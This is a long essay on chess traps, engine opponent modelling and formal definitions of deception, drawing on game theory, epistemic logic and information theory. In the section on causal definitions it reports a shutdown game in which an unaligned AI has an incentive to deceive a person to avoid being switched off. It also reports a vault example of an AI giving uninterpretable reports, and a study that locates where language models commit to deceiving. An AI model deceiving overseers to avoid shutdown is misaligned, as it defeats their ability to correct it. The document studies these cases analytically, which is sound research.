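Profit is what the engine gains if the opponent picks the wrong reply. Trappiness is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to reflect how easily the opponent could miss the trap.

Fang and colleagues compute trappiness from the last two search depths. Let u be the opponent's score for the reply at the second-greatest depth and m the score at the greatest. If u is no higher than m, trappiness is 0. Otherwise it rises with the drop from u to m, reaching 0.75 when the drop equals the absolute value of m and 1 when it is four times that. For a reply that falls from +2 to −4, the drop is 6 and trappiness is about 0.79. If the correct reply would have held the engine to +1, the profit is 3 and the trap is worth about 2.4. An engine that adds a quarter of this to the guaranteed score of +1 gets 1.6, so it chooses the trap over a safe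 move worth 1.5.

With one right and one wrong reply, E(m) equals W(m) plus p times the profit, so trappiness takes the place of p. But that does not make trappiness a real probability, and it does not account for whatever else might tempt an opponent. Fang and colleagues also note that the traps fail against an opponent who searches every move more deeply than the engine does.

Shallow search is a poor guide to what people will play, as the earlier comparison between human moves and depth-limited Stockfish showed. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, a neural network that learns from Lichess games to predict human moves without any search. Each of its nine versions learned from players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900, and predicts best near that level. The same team trained another network to predict whether a player is about to make a large mistake,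 and it did much better than simpler methods.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games. Allie takes into account both players' ratings and the earlier moves of the game. On about 884,000 test positions, which excluded the first moves of each game and moves made in time trouble, its first choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time. The version of Maia closest to the players' rating scored 51.6%, and the general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 scored 53.7%. Doubling the size of Allie's network helped only a little, and the team concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit.

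The 55.7% accuracy measures how often the model's top prediction is right, but setting a trap requires the probability of one particular mistake. For B, the engine only needs to determine whether that probability is above or below 1/6. A model whose top prediction is wrong nearly half the time could still give good probabilities. The accuracy figures don't show whether Allie's probabilities are good enough, especially for mistakes that people seldom make.

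Maia is not designed to set traps. A version of it might play 3...Nd4, without estimating how White will reply, because players at the rating it imitates do. The people it learned from may have been hoping that White would take the pawn. The move has a lower W than the alternatives, but putting the strongest reply into the engine's opponent model would change nothing, because Maia has no opponent model.

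Even with a good model of an opponent, it may be hard to work out how to exploit them. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) study a fully rational player facing one who looks only k moves ahead and picks the action with the best heuristic score at that depth. Their results mainly concern games with hidden information, but they also cover opponents who see everything. If such an opponent looks one move ahead and does not break ties in the rational player's favor, the time needed to compute the best way to exploit them grows manageably with the size of the game tree. With deeper lookahead or hidden information, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Kroer and Sandholm also warn that if the rational player is wrong about the opponent's heuristic, the opponent may end up exploiting the rational player.

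### Contempt

Chess programmers have long used a simpler device, the contempt factor, which sets the score an engine assigns to a draw. Against a weaker opponent, they might set it to −0.3 instead of 0. The engine will then play on from a position it scores at −0.2 rather than repeat moves for a draw.

The engine has accepted a position that it evaluates as slightly worse. People usually use the setting because a weaker player will probably make a mistake later, but the engine cannot predict which mistake or when. Its only information about the opponent is a single number that a person typed in.

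Opponent modelling can happen entirely outside the program. Donkers describes how programmers adapt an engine's opening moves and evaluation function to the next opponent, and reports that the Deep Blue team benefited from working with grandmasters who had studied Kasparov's games. An engine prepared this way can still assume the strongest reply at every step, so only the people who chose the opening might be counting on a mistake.

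The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has a more elaborate version called WDL (win, draw, loss) contempt, which adjusts the engine's estimates of the three results to suit the players' level. *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) announced improvements meant to make these estimates, and therefore the engine's chosen lines, more realistic for that level. In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) looked for promising openings against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower, roughly 2300 against 2700. The lines the engine rates as promising therefore depend on the players' assumed level as well as on the board and the rules.

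### Winning without a queen

Contempt is most useful when the engine starts with a serious handicap, as in odds chess, where the stronger player begins without a piece. An engine that starts a knight or a queen down is almost certainly lost against the strongest replies, so all its moves have the same game value. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman recalls that the project began when a member of the Leela team suggested that contempt would make the engine play much better in such games.

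The team later trained special networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training games in which Leela, with contempt enabled, played against an engine that imitated strong human play. In an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and ten extra seconds a move, the new version gave knight odds and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier results at that speed came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters.

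Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest with a larger handicap, in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. The first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. In the first 300 games, mostly at three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% against international masters and a grandmaster. The organizers then allowed an extra second per move. Leela played more than 400 further games against masters and grandmasters before Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in fast chess, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. Felix Xie had the next best result, 25 to 32.

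Since Leela began these games in a lost position, each of its wins required at least one serious mistake by the opponent. Some of these mistakes happened without a trap. Leela often played for closed positions in which its opponent could not easily see how to make progress without giving back material, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Time pressure also helped. Leela performed over 100 rating points better at the faster speeds, though its opponents had less practice in those games too.

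*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) uses a controlled comparison to show more clearly what expecting mistakes contributes. Leela's sampling search normally keeps favoring the moves that do best for the side to play. Joshi's version does the same on the engine's turns, but on the opponent's turns it does so only for a fixed number of trials, then picks replies at random in the proportions reached by then.

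Suppose the limit is five trials, and after move B the search has tried the wrong reply four times and the right one once. The engine will keep giving the wrong reply 80% of the trials, however much it later learns about the two replies. B then scores about 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. This score is E(m), with the opponent modelled as the engine itself after very little search. Removing the limit restores the ordinary search.

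Joshi had both versions play a fixed opponent at queen odds:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Beyond a certain point, ordinary search did worse the more it calculated. Joshi explains that it began to play like engines built for normal chess, which are weaker at odds. With more trials, it expects the opponent to play closer to perfectly, which is of little use in a lost position. When the opponent's predicted replies were held fixed, extra calculation only helped. Joshi also reports that the Leela bots gained about 150 rating points against people online after adopting this method, though not in a controlled test.

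Joshi's engine needs no data on human mistakes. It favors moves after which its quick and slower assessments disagree, much as trappy minimax does. When it played normal chess against itself with a low limit, the games had more sacrifices, trapped pieces and decisive results. Joshi notes that some of the moves it favored were good against weak opponents but could be objectively bad.

### Scores that contain old mistakes

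An engine such as AlphaZero may depend on mistakes even though nobody gave it an opponent model. According to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), AlphaZero's network estimates the expected result from each position, and training adjusts that estimate toward the results of the program's own games. During training, the program picked the first 30 moves of each game partly at random to explore more positions.

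The estimate therefore describes how games went between imperfect players. For example, a sacrifice might lead to a draw with best play but be difficult to defend against. If earlier versions of the program defended correctly in 80% of the training games and lost the rest, the network will learn a value of about +0.2 for the attacker. A quiet move that leads to an easier draw might have a learned value of +0.05. The engine will choose the sacrifice, even though both moves have a game value of 0.

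Allie is similar because it learns to evaluate positions from the results of human games. If people often lose a defensible position, Allie tends to score it badly for the defender, and the version of Allie that searches uses this score to choose its moves.

The check that replaces the predicted reply with the strongest one does not catch this, because the mistakes are in the values v(m, r) rather than the probabilities q(r | m). Even a strict minimax search would carry those mistakes back to the current position. The values would have to be corrected, for instance by searching much further from both positions or by comparing networks from early and late in training. If the newer network defends better and no longer prefers the sacrifice, the old preference probably came from earlier networks' mistakes.

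Further training should weaken the effect, since the engine's opponents improve along with it. But the effect may persist, because no version plays perfectly. Such an engine makes no predictions about its current opponent. It would make the same sacrifice against an opponent who never errs, because its score reflects mistakes it made while playing itself.

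## Definitions that require hidden information

On an informational definition, deception must misrepresent or conceal something the other party cannot observe. A chess engine may play 3...Nd4 because it predicts that White will take the pawn, but White can still see the whole position. The same is true when an engine plays Légal's sacrifice on its merits. If the definition is right, neither engine deceives White, even though the first relies on a mistake.

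Lyman (2009) puts this view informally in *Serious pursuers rarely bluff*, saying that deception and concealment have no real place in competitive chess because there is "little to hide". John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, goes further and denies that chess is a game at all. In a passage from Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, quoted in *Real life is not like chess where all the information is visible*, he calls chess "a well-defined form of computation" and says that real games consist of bluffing and "little tactics of deception". He grants that chess players may be unable to work out the answers, but he doesn't treat this as an opportunity for deception.

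### Sobel's definition

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives a more precise version from economics, using a model with a Sender and a Receiver. The Sender learns the state of the world θ, which the Receiver does not know, and sends a message m. The Receiver sees the message, forms a belief µ(· | m) about the state and makes a decision. Messages can be actions as well as words. In poker, the state would be the Sender's hand, the message would be a bet, and the Receiver would decide whether to call or fold.

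Sobel keeps lying and deception apart. A message is a lie if, by its accepted meaning, it rules out the true state. Whether anyone believes it is irrelevant. Deception does depend on what the Receiver comes to believe. A message m is deceptive in state θ if the Sender could have sent another message n, one that leaves the true state some probability, such that

µ(· | m) = p·µ(· | n) + (1 − p)·ρ,

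where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, the belief after m is the belief after n mixed with something completely wrong.

Suppose a poker player has a weak hand. After a small bet, the opponent would put the chance of a weak hand at 80%, and after a large bet at 40%. The large bet is deceptive, with p = 1/2 and ρ placing all its weight on a strong hand.

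This test compares a message with the other messages the Sender could have sent, so a Sender who says something true can still deceive by leaving out part of the truth. The comparison also means that a Sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving, and that nobody can deceive a Receiver who ignores messages. The formula uses the beliefs the Sender expects the Receiver to form. Sobel treats harm to the Receiver separately and calls it damage.

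Sobel states that deception cannot occur in an equilibrium of a perfect-information game. In equilibrium, each player responds optimally to the other's strategy, and their beliefs fit those strategies. Sobel gives no separate proof, but the result follows from the formula. If the Receiver knows θ, they assign the true state probability 1 after any message. The right-hand side gives the true state a probability of at most p, which is below 1, so the equation cannot hold.

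In poker, by contrast, even a fully rational opponent can be wrong about a particular hand. Players who bluff at the right frequency deceive in Sobel's sense, even though their opponents know exactly how often they bluff.

### An incentive to deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines deception without referring to beliefs, because people disagree about whether AI systems have any. It represents a game as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the player observes the variable before deciding. The definition applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Let S be the possible deceiver, T the target, D a decision of T's and V the variable that S may be deceiving T about.

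- S has an incentive to influence D if S could have played some worse strategy to which every best response by T would lead to a different D.
- S has an incentive to signal V if S has an incentive to influence D, but would have none if T observed V.
- S has an incentive to deceive T about V if S has an incentive to signal V and T decides differently from how T would after observing V.

Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a person's preferences, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the person then decides whether to switch it off. The system gets 1 point for helping if it is aligned or for not helping if it is unaligned, and loses 1 otherwise. It also gets 10 for staying on and loses 10 if the person switches it off. In one equilibrium, the system always helps, and the person would switch it off only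 if it didn't help.

If the system helped only when aligned, the person would switch it off half the time, so the system has an incentive to influence that decision. If the person could see whether the system was aligned, its behavior would not affect the decision, and the person would switch off an unaligned system, which never happens in the equilibrium. The system therefore has an incentive to deceive.

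Proposition 1 in the paper, the one that matters for chess, is that nobody has an incentive to signal V to T if T observes V before every decision. In that case, the diagram already has an arrow from V to each of T's decisions. S has an incentive to signal V to T only if S has an incentive to influence one of those decisions, D, and adding an arrow from V to D would remove that incentive. Here the added arrow duplicates an existing one, so the game and its equilibria stay the same, and any incentive to influence D remains. S therefore has no incentive to signal V to T. An incentive to deceive requires an incentive to signal, so nobody has an incentive to deceive T about V either.

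In the Shilling Gambit, White can see that Black's knight has left c6, the black queen can reach g5, and the g2 pawn is undefended. By Proposition 1, Black has no incentive to deceive White about any of this.

White is instead mistaken about whether 4.Nxe5 is safe. The board doesn't show the answer, so the diagram need not contain an arrow from the answer to White's decision. At a Nash equilibrium, though, the argument extends to this case. The position determines the answer, so any strategy that uses both plays the same as some strategy that uses the position alone. Adding the arrow therefore gives White no new way to play, and the proof still holds. The proof requires only that White may use any strategy, including those that no bounded player could compute.

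### False claims about face-down cards

Researchers who need many labelled examples of deception have a practical reason to prefer games with hidden information. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) wanted to find the point in a language model's written reasoning at which the model commits to deceiving someone. They write that deception arises from asymmetric access to information, and they built five environments in which one party knows something the other doesn't.

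The card game Bluff is the simplest case. On each turn, a player puts down zero or more cards face down and claims that they are all of an announced rank. If the opponent challenges the claim instead of passing, the players check the cards. A play counts as deceptive if and only if at least one card does not match the claim. Because players may put down no cards, they can always play honestly.

A program can use this rule to label examples. Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's reasoning after a chosen sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured the share of continuations that were deceptive. Depending on the model, between 26% and 44% of the deceptive Bluff examples contained a sentence that raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Across all five environments, they sampled more than 94 million continuations, far too many for people to label.

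The Bluff label is closer to what Sobel calls a lie than to what he calls deception. It depends on whether the claim matches the cards, regardless of what the opponent believes, so a false claim that fools nobody still counts.

Labelling behavior as deceptive becomes less convincing when there is no explicit claim to check. In another environment, a guide who sees a whole maze advises an explorer who sees only the nearby part. Any advice that does not follow a shortest path counts as deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that this confuses poor advice with deceptive intent. Under a similar rule for chess, every inferior move would count as deceptive, including both the Shilling Gambit and ordinary blunders.

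Two mathematical papers also tie deception to an information advantage. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) adds asymmetric information to a class of games to make deception possible. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026) describes as "deceptive" an agent that knows how another agent is adjusting its behavior and uses this knowledge to steer the outcome without the other agent's awareness.

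That second usage could include some chess engines. Both players can see the board, but the opponent may not know that an engine with an accurate opponent model can predict their reply. On this view, an engine that plays 3...Nd4 because of its opponent model might deceive, while a minimax engine would not. But the hidden fact would then be about the engine, and White could know all about the engine and still misjudge the capture.

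Other researchers place more emphasis on the target's limits. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies players who shape an opponent's expectations over many rounds and then exploit those expectations. The opponents learn by simple rules based on counts, and part of the paper covers opponents with limited memory.

### Seeing the position and working it out

Sobel's result and Proposition 1 both assume that players respond optimally. To see how much depends on this assumption, we can replace White's best response with what a particular weak player would do and change nothing else.

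Proposition 1 still holds after this change for anything White directly observes, because duplicating an arrow makes no difference to a weak player either. Visibility is therefore enough to rule out an incentive to deceive White about where the pieces stand. But the proposition no longer extends to whether 4.Nxe5 is safe, because a weak player who learns that the capture is a mistake will stop making it, just as a poker player who sees the opponent's cards will stop calling a strong hand. The conclusion that nobody can deceive White about what follows from the position requires White to reason perfectly as well as see the board.

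A simplified version of the game shows what the definition then implies. Black can play only 3...Nd4 or 3...Nf6, and White decides only whether to take the pawn on e5. Taking it is a mistake in both cases, but White notices this after 3...Nf6, where Black's knight on c6 can recapture, and not after 3...Nd4.

Black does best with 3...Nd4, and White takes the pawn. White would have left the pawn alone after 3...Nf6, so Black has an incentive to influence White's decision. If White knew whether the capture was a mistake, White would never take, and Black's choice would no longer affect the decision. White's actual decision also differs from the one White would make with that knowledge. Black therefore has an incentive to deceive White about whether the capture is a mistake, even though White can see every piece.

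This result changes if Black can also play 3...Nb8, which does leave the pawn unprotected. An informed White will then take the pawn after 3...Nb8 and leave it after the other moves. Black can now influence the decision even when White makes no mistakes, so Black no longer has an incentive to signal in the required sense. Ward and colleagues note that they cannot separate the two effects when an action both signals something and influences the target in another way. Chess moves nearly always do both, because they change the position as well as the opponent's view of it. Sobel's model has a similar restriction, since the Sender's message may affect the Receiver's payoff only through the Receiver's decision.

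### Sobel's definition outside equilibrium

Sobel's impossibility result is about equilibrium, but his definition of deception applies more widely. He explicitly declines to restrict the Receiver to equilibrium behavior, and he allows the two players to hold different beliefs. When their beliefs differ, the definition takes the Sender's point of view, and an attempt to deceive may fail because the Sender has misjudged the Receiver.

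One of his examples is a game from the work of David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel. The players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and Column loses whatever Row wins:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

Row and Column play the game twice. Half of the Row players are coarse reasoners, who always play U in this equilibrium. The rest are rational and play U in the first round to get 5, then switch to D, which gets them 7 because Column has moved to R.

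Column sees the first U but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Column knows that rational Row players choose U half the time overall, but not that they do so only in the first round. By Bayes's rule, Column puts the chance of facing a coarse player at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The true chance is still 1/2, because both types open with U. Column now expects another U with probability 5/6, and R is the better reply whenever that probability is above 7/9. With the correct probability of 1/2, Column would have played L, and Row would have gained nothing by switching to D.

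Sobel classifies the rational player's first move as deceptive. He cares less about where Column's beliefs come from than that Row understands them. A better reasoner with the same information would not have been deceived, so limited reasoning can determine whether a player is deceived.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions to make others draw false inferences and to take advantage of those inferences. They hold that fully rational players cannot be deceived, because such players understand their opponent's strategy correctly. Sobel disagrees, holding that a rational poker player can be deceived about a single hand.

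In the example, Column still doesn't know which type of Row player it is facing. Jehiel's *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005) had already modelled coarse reasoning in games with perfect information. To model deception, Jehiel and Ettinger added different types of player, and they called this addition essential. So even in a theory that starts from limited reasoning, the target is wrong about something it can't observe.

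Receivers like Column are probably common. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), people received a series of messages from senders who might be hostile. About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the most important period and then lied. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution at that point. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the participants reason coarsely.

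In chess, too, a trap can involve hidden information, because the board doesn't show how skilled a player is. White may take 3...Nd4 as a sign that Black is careless and capture the pawn for that reason. An informational definition can then count the trap as deception about Black. But the trap also works against a program that captures the pawn after a shallow search, without estimating Black's skill.

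Sobel's definition can be applied to the position itself, with Black as the Sender and the third move as the message. The state is whether it would be a mistake for White to take on e5 next, and it would be after both 3...Nd4 and 3...Nf6. Suppose Black expects White to put the chance of a mistake at 30% after 3...Nd4 and at 95% after 3...Nf6. The formula then holds with p = 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so 3...Nd4 is deceptive by this definition.

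Sobel's model is hard to apply here because chance settles the state before the Sender acts, whereas Black's move creates the position that White has to judge. We could choose a fact that is fixed in advance, such as the fact that 4.Nxe5 is a mistake if Black has played 3...Nd4. After 3...Nf6, White has no reason to think about that line, and might have judged it just as badly if asked. None of Black's other moves would have left White better informed about it. So 3...Nd4 lets White act on a misjudgement without making it worse, and is therefore not deceptive.

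Sobel's examples all involve states settled by chance, so they don't show which choice is right. If the state is whether the tempting capture is a mistake, his definition also covers sound sacrifices, since it doesn't depend on who gains. A person who played 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line expecting Black to misjudge the queen capture would be deceiving Black, but a minimax engine that played the same move would not, because it chooses moves on the assumption that Black will find the right reply.

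### Why one might still require something hidden

Defenders of an informational definition can accept all this and reply that we still need to distinguish misreporting facts from setting a hard problem. Strong players beat weaker ones largely by reaching positions the weaker ones cannot handle. If that counted as deception, most good play against a weaker opponent would be deceptive, and the word would no longer separate deception from ordinary skilled play.

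A definition based on what players can observe is one we can check. In Bluff, we only have to turn over the cards. If the definition instead depended on what White could have worked out, we would need to know White's skill, the time on the clock and how carefully White was looking to decide whether 3...Nd4 was deceptive. The same move might deceive a player in a three-minute game but not in a two-hour one. Sobel raises a similar problem in discussing the US Federal Trade Commission, which judges deceptive practices by their effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. He points out that a reasonable receiver might be credulous or fully rational, and that the choice affects what counts as deception.

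A definition that requires hidden information must specify what has to be hidden. In *Deception Chess*, a player faced the engine Komodo 12 with the help of three advisers, one honest and two deceptive, whose roles had been assigned at random and in private. An adviser who recommends a losing move as a good one plainly deceives the player, even though the resulting false belief is about a position the player can see in full. An informational definition can count this as deception because the adviser misreports an opinion that the player cannot observe. Black makes no such report by playing 3...Nd4. The move has no accepted meaning such as "this pawn is free", and White has no reason to treat an opponent's move as advice.

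Ward and colleagues give a harder case. An AI system knows whether a diamond is in a vault, and a person has to guess from its report. The system earns its reward for precise predictions, so it gives coordinates too exact for the person to understand instead of saying whether the diamond is there. In their model, all these precise reports are a single message, identical whether or not the diamond is in the vault, so the person learns nothing and the system has an incentive to deceive. Yet real coordinates would reveal the answer to someone able to interpret them. If we may treat a visible report as uninformative because the person cannot process it, we could treat the safety of 4.Nxe5 as hidden from White for the same reason.

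One can answer that the diamond might have been elsewhere, and that no amount of thought would locate it without the report, whereas the result of 4.Nxe5 follows from the rules and the position. This keeps chess traps out of the definition, but it also excludes other cases. Suppose a seller prints every fee in a contract as part of a formula that few buyers can work out. The total follows from what the buyer has read, so under this definition the seller has hidden nothing and has not deceived anyone about the price. Anyone who thinks the seller has deceived the buyers must either stop requiring hidden information or define information relative to what a buyer can compute.

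## Definitions that depend on how much a player can compute

A buyer who cannot work out a fee formula has all the facts needed to find the price but still doesn't know it. On a computational definition, one can deceive people about something even if they have all the facts and lack only the computation to work it out. Such a definition requires an account of how someone can have all the facts that settle a question without knowing the answer, a possibility that the standard theories of knowledge and information rule out.

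### Knowing the rules but not the result

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that the person cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that anyone who knows a set of statements must then also know everything that follows from them, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. A person who knows p must therefore also know q, because p is true in every world the person cannot rule out, and so q is too.

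Let p be the rules of chess together with the position after White's fifth move in Légal's line, and let q be the statement that taking the queen allows White to force mate. Black knows p, so according to this logic Black also knows q and cannot take the queen by mistake. The logic also implies that everyone who has learned the rules knows whether chess is a draw with perfect play.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka wrote in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) that someone who knows p may not know q, even if q follows from p, because they may fail to see the connection. He suggested calling the denial of q "indefensible" for such a person. Critics replied that the fault lies in the person's limited ability to reason, not in the statement.

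In the 1970s Hintikka and others tried adding "impossible possible worlds", which contain a contradiction that the person has not noticed. When Black takes the queen, Black has in mind a world with the same rules and pieces in which White has no mate. No such world could exist, but Black has not looked far enough ahead to rule it out. Adding these worlds makes it possible to describe a false belief about a fully visible position, but it doesn't specify which impossible worlds a particular player will fail to rule out.

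Theories of information have the same problem. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace it to the principle that a statement is more informative the less probable it is. A statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits of information, so a statement that is certain to be true carries none. Every valid deduction corresponds to a statement of the form "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion", which is certain to be true, so under this principle deduction never gives us new information. Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked what the point of logic and mathematics would be if it were true.

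The philosopher Carl Hempel had answered that a conclusion can be psychologically new to us because we didn't realize the premises contained it. That is a fair description of Black's situation, but it gives no way to measure how hard the conclusion was for Black to reach.

Hintikka proposed such a measure. He distinguished depth information, which includes everything that follows from a statement, from surface information, which one can always compute and which grows as one reasons. D'Agostino and Floridi object that his measure works only for certain deductions in richer kinds of logic. In propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "not", a mechanical procedure can check any inference, so Hintikka counted surface and depth information as equal. By the same reasoning, a chess player would already have all the information about a position, because a mechanical procedure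 can compute its value, even if the player could never finish that procedure.

D'Agostino and Floridi's own approach fits chess better. They judge how hard an inference is by how much a reasoner has to suppose beyond the premises. Given "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", a reasoner can reach C by supposing A, then supposing B, and finding that C follows either way. Harder inferences require suppositions within suppositions. If we limit how deeply a reasoner can nest them, checking an inference takes a manageable amount of time. Raising the limit allows more inferences, but checking them takes longer.

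This limit on how deeply a reasoner can nest suppositions resembles a chess program's search depth. A player nests suppositions in much the same way when thinking, "suppose I take the queen, and suppose White then checks me on f7." *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) therefore describes the standard theory's ideal reasoner as a limiting case that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow.

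### Information that a reader can use

Someone who sees an encrypted message may still be unable to work out what it says. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can easily decrypt it. In the RSA scheme, the public key consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The ciphertext of a message m is the remainder when m^e is divided by n.

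RSA encryption with n = 33 and e = 3 turns the message 4 into 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 can try every number from 0 to 32 and find that only 4 fits. When n is 2,048 bits long, that search would take far too long, and no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough. Senders also mix in random data so that an eavesdropper cannot test guesses about likely messages. The eavesdropper then learns practically nothing about the message, even though the public key and ciphertext together determine it.

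By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the encrypted message is as informative as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this unlimited reader with a set V of prediction rules that a particular reader can use. A rule f takes an observation x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty after the observation is

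H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V achieves.

H_V(Y) is the same quantity without the observation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this measure equals Shannon's. For an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a message, it is close to zero. Decrypting the message increases it, although processing cannot add information by Shannon's measure. An annotator who writes the mating line under a chess diagram also increases it for a reader who had not seen the line.

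Suppose a chess coach collects positions in which Black can take a queen, and taking it is a mistake in half of them. A pupil who hasn't seen the position can do no better than give each answer a 50% chance, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A pupil who can always work out the answer from the board has no uncertainty left, so the board provides one bit of usable information. A second pupil judges four positions in five correctly but can't tell which ones, so they do best by always giving their own judgment an 80% chance of being right. That leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the board provides about 0.28 bits of usable information. It provides no usable information to a beginner who can only guess, even though all three pupils see the same positions.

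V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues always let the reader ignore the observation. But a player who falls into a trap would often have done better to ignore the board. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, which can show this because it scores each case separately. It compares the probability that the reader gives to the right answer with and without the observation. The second pupil scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about +0.68 bits, when right and log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits, when wrong. The average over four correct verdicts and one wrong one is the same 0.28 bits as before.

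The single-case score distinguishes ignorance from error. The eavesdropper scores about zero on every message, while a pupil who confidently takes a poisoned queen scores below zero. But a negative score is not enough for deception, since a competent forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain also scores below zero on the days when it rains. To connect the error to the other player, one would have to compare the score with those that the other player's alternative moves would have produced, much as Sobel compares messages.

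Calculating V-information requires choosing a question for the reader to answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does not. They consider every program P that can model some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the lowest value of

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which represents the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which represents whatever still looks random to that observer.

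A pseudorandom generator might expand a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. By Shannon's measure, the output contains at most 256 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, almost all of the output looks random to an observer limited to polynomial time, and it contains almost no structure for that observer to learn.

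Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information for an observer who could not have worked everything out from the rules, and AlphaZero is one of their examples. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, and the program uses no human games, yet training produces a large network that plays better than any person. Shannon's theory cannot account for what the network has learned, because everything in the network follows from a short description.

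*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to investors, who may face a partly deterministic market and still have to discover how it works. It notes that someone who has a market simulator's source code may have little left to learn from it. Chess players, by contrast, have the complete rules but still have a great deal to learn, because working out every possible game takes too long.

Epiplexity helps distinguish hard problems that a player could learn to solve from those that practice would not help with. A player who has seen Légal's mate a few times will recognize the pattern with the pieces on slightly different squares, but an eavesdropper can study encrypted messages for years without getting better at reading them. The measure applies to whole collections of data, though, so it cannot show whether a particular move misled a particular player.

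### Games designed to mislead programs

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) come close to stating a computational definition of deception. They call a game deceptive if its designer has arranged the rewards, or another feature, to lead a player away from the best way of playing. They accept that withholding information is one way to do this, but they study games in which a program has full access to the current state and the rules. They say that unlimited computation would make deception impossible in such games, because a program could examine every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. Sobel's equilibrium result similarly rules out deception between perfect reasoners in perfect-information games.

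Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of trap that exploit the shortcuts real programs need. A greed trap offers a small reward now that puts a larger one out of reach, which works on programs that look only a short way ahead, the same limit that causes the horizon effect. A smoothness trap hides the best solution among many terrible ones, which works on programs that rely on good solutions being close to each other. A generality trap works on programs that form a sensible general rule and wrongly apply it to an exception.

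They built simple arcade games around these traps and added Butterflies, an existing game that had prompted the project. They ran 36 programs from a general video-game competition ten times each on every level. The table gives the number of runs, out of 360, in which a program played rationally by the researchers' definition.

| Game | What tempts the program | What scores better | Rational runs |
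|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | A path with coins nearby | A path with more coins further on | 116 (32%) |
| DeceptiZelda, level 1 | A safe exit worth little | A 10-point exit beyond moving enemies | 4 (1%) |
| SisterSaviour | Killing hostages for 2 points each | Rescuing them for 1 point each, which makes it possible to defeat enemies worth 14 | 14 (4%) |
| Invest | Keeping points already earned | Paying 3 points, for example, and getting 8 back later | 124 (34%) |
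| Flower | Picking a seed at once | Waiting while its value grows to as much as 10 | 133 (37%) |
| Butterflies | Catching them all quickly | Letting more hatch first | 158 (44%) |
| WaferThinMints, no exit | Eating every mint | Stopping at nine, because the tenth is fatal | 235 (65%) |
| WaferThinMints, with exit | Leaving early and winning | Eating nine before leaving | 48 (13%) |

Across all eleven levels, about 27% of the runs were rational by this standard. No program succeeded on every level, and the top three each succeeded at least once on eight of them. The rankings changed a lot from game to game. In Butterflies, a simple greedy search that finished 33rd overall played rationally nine times out of ten, while the overall winner did so only twice.

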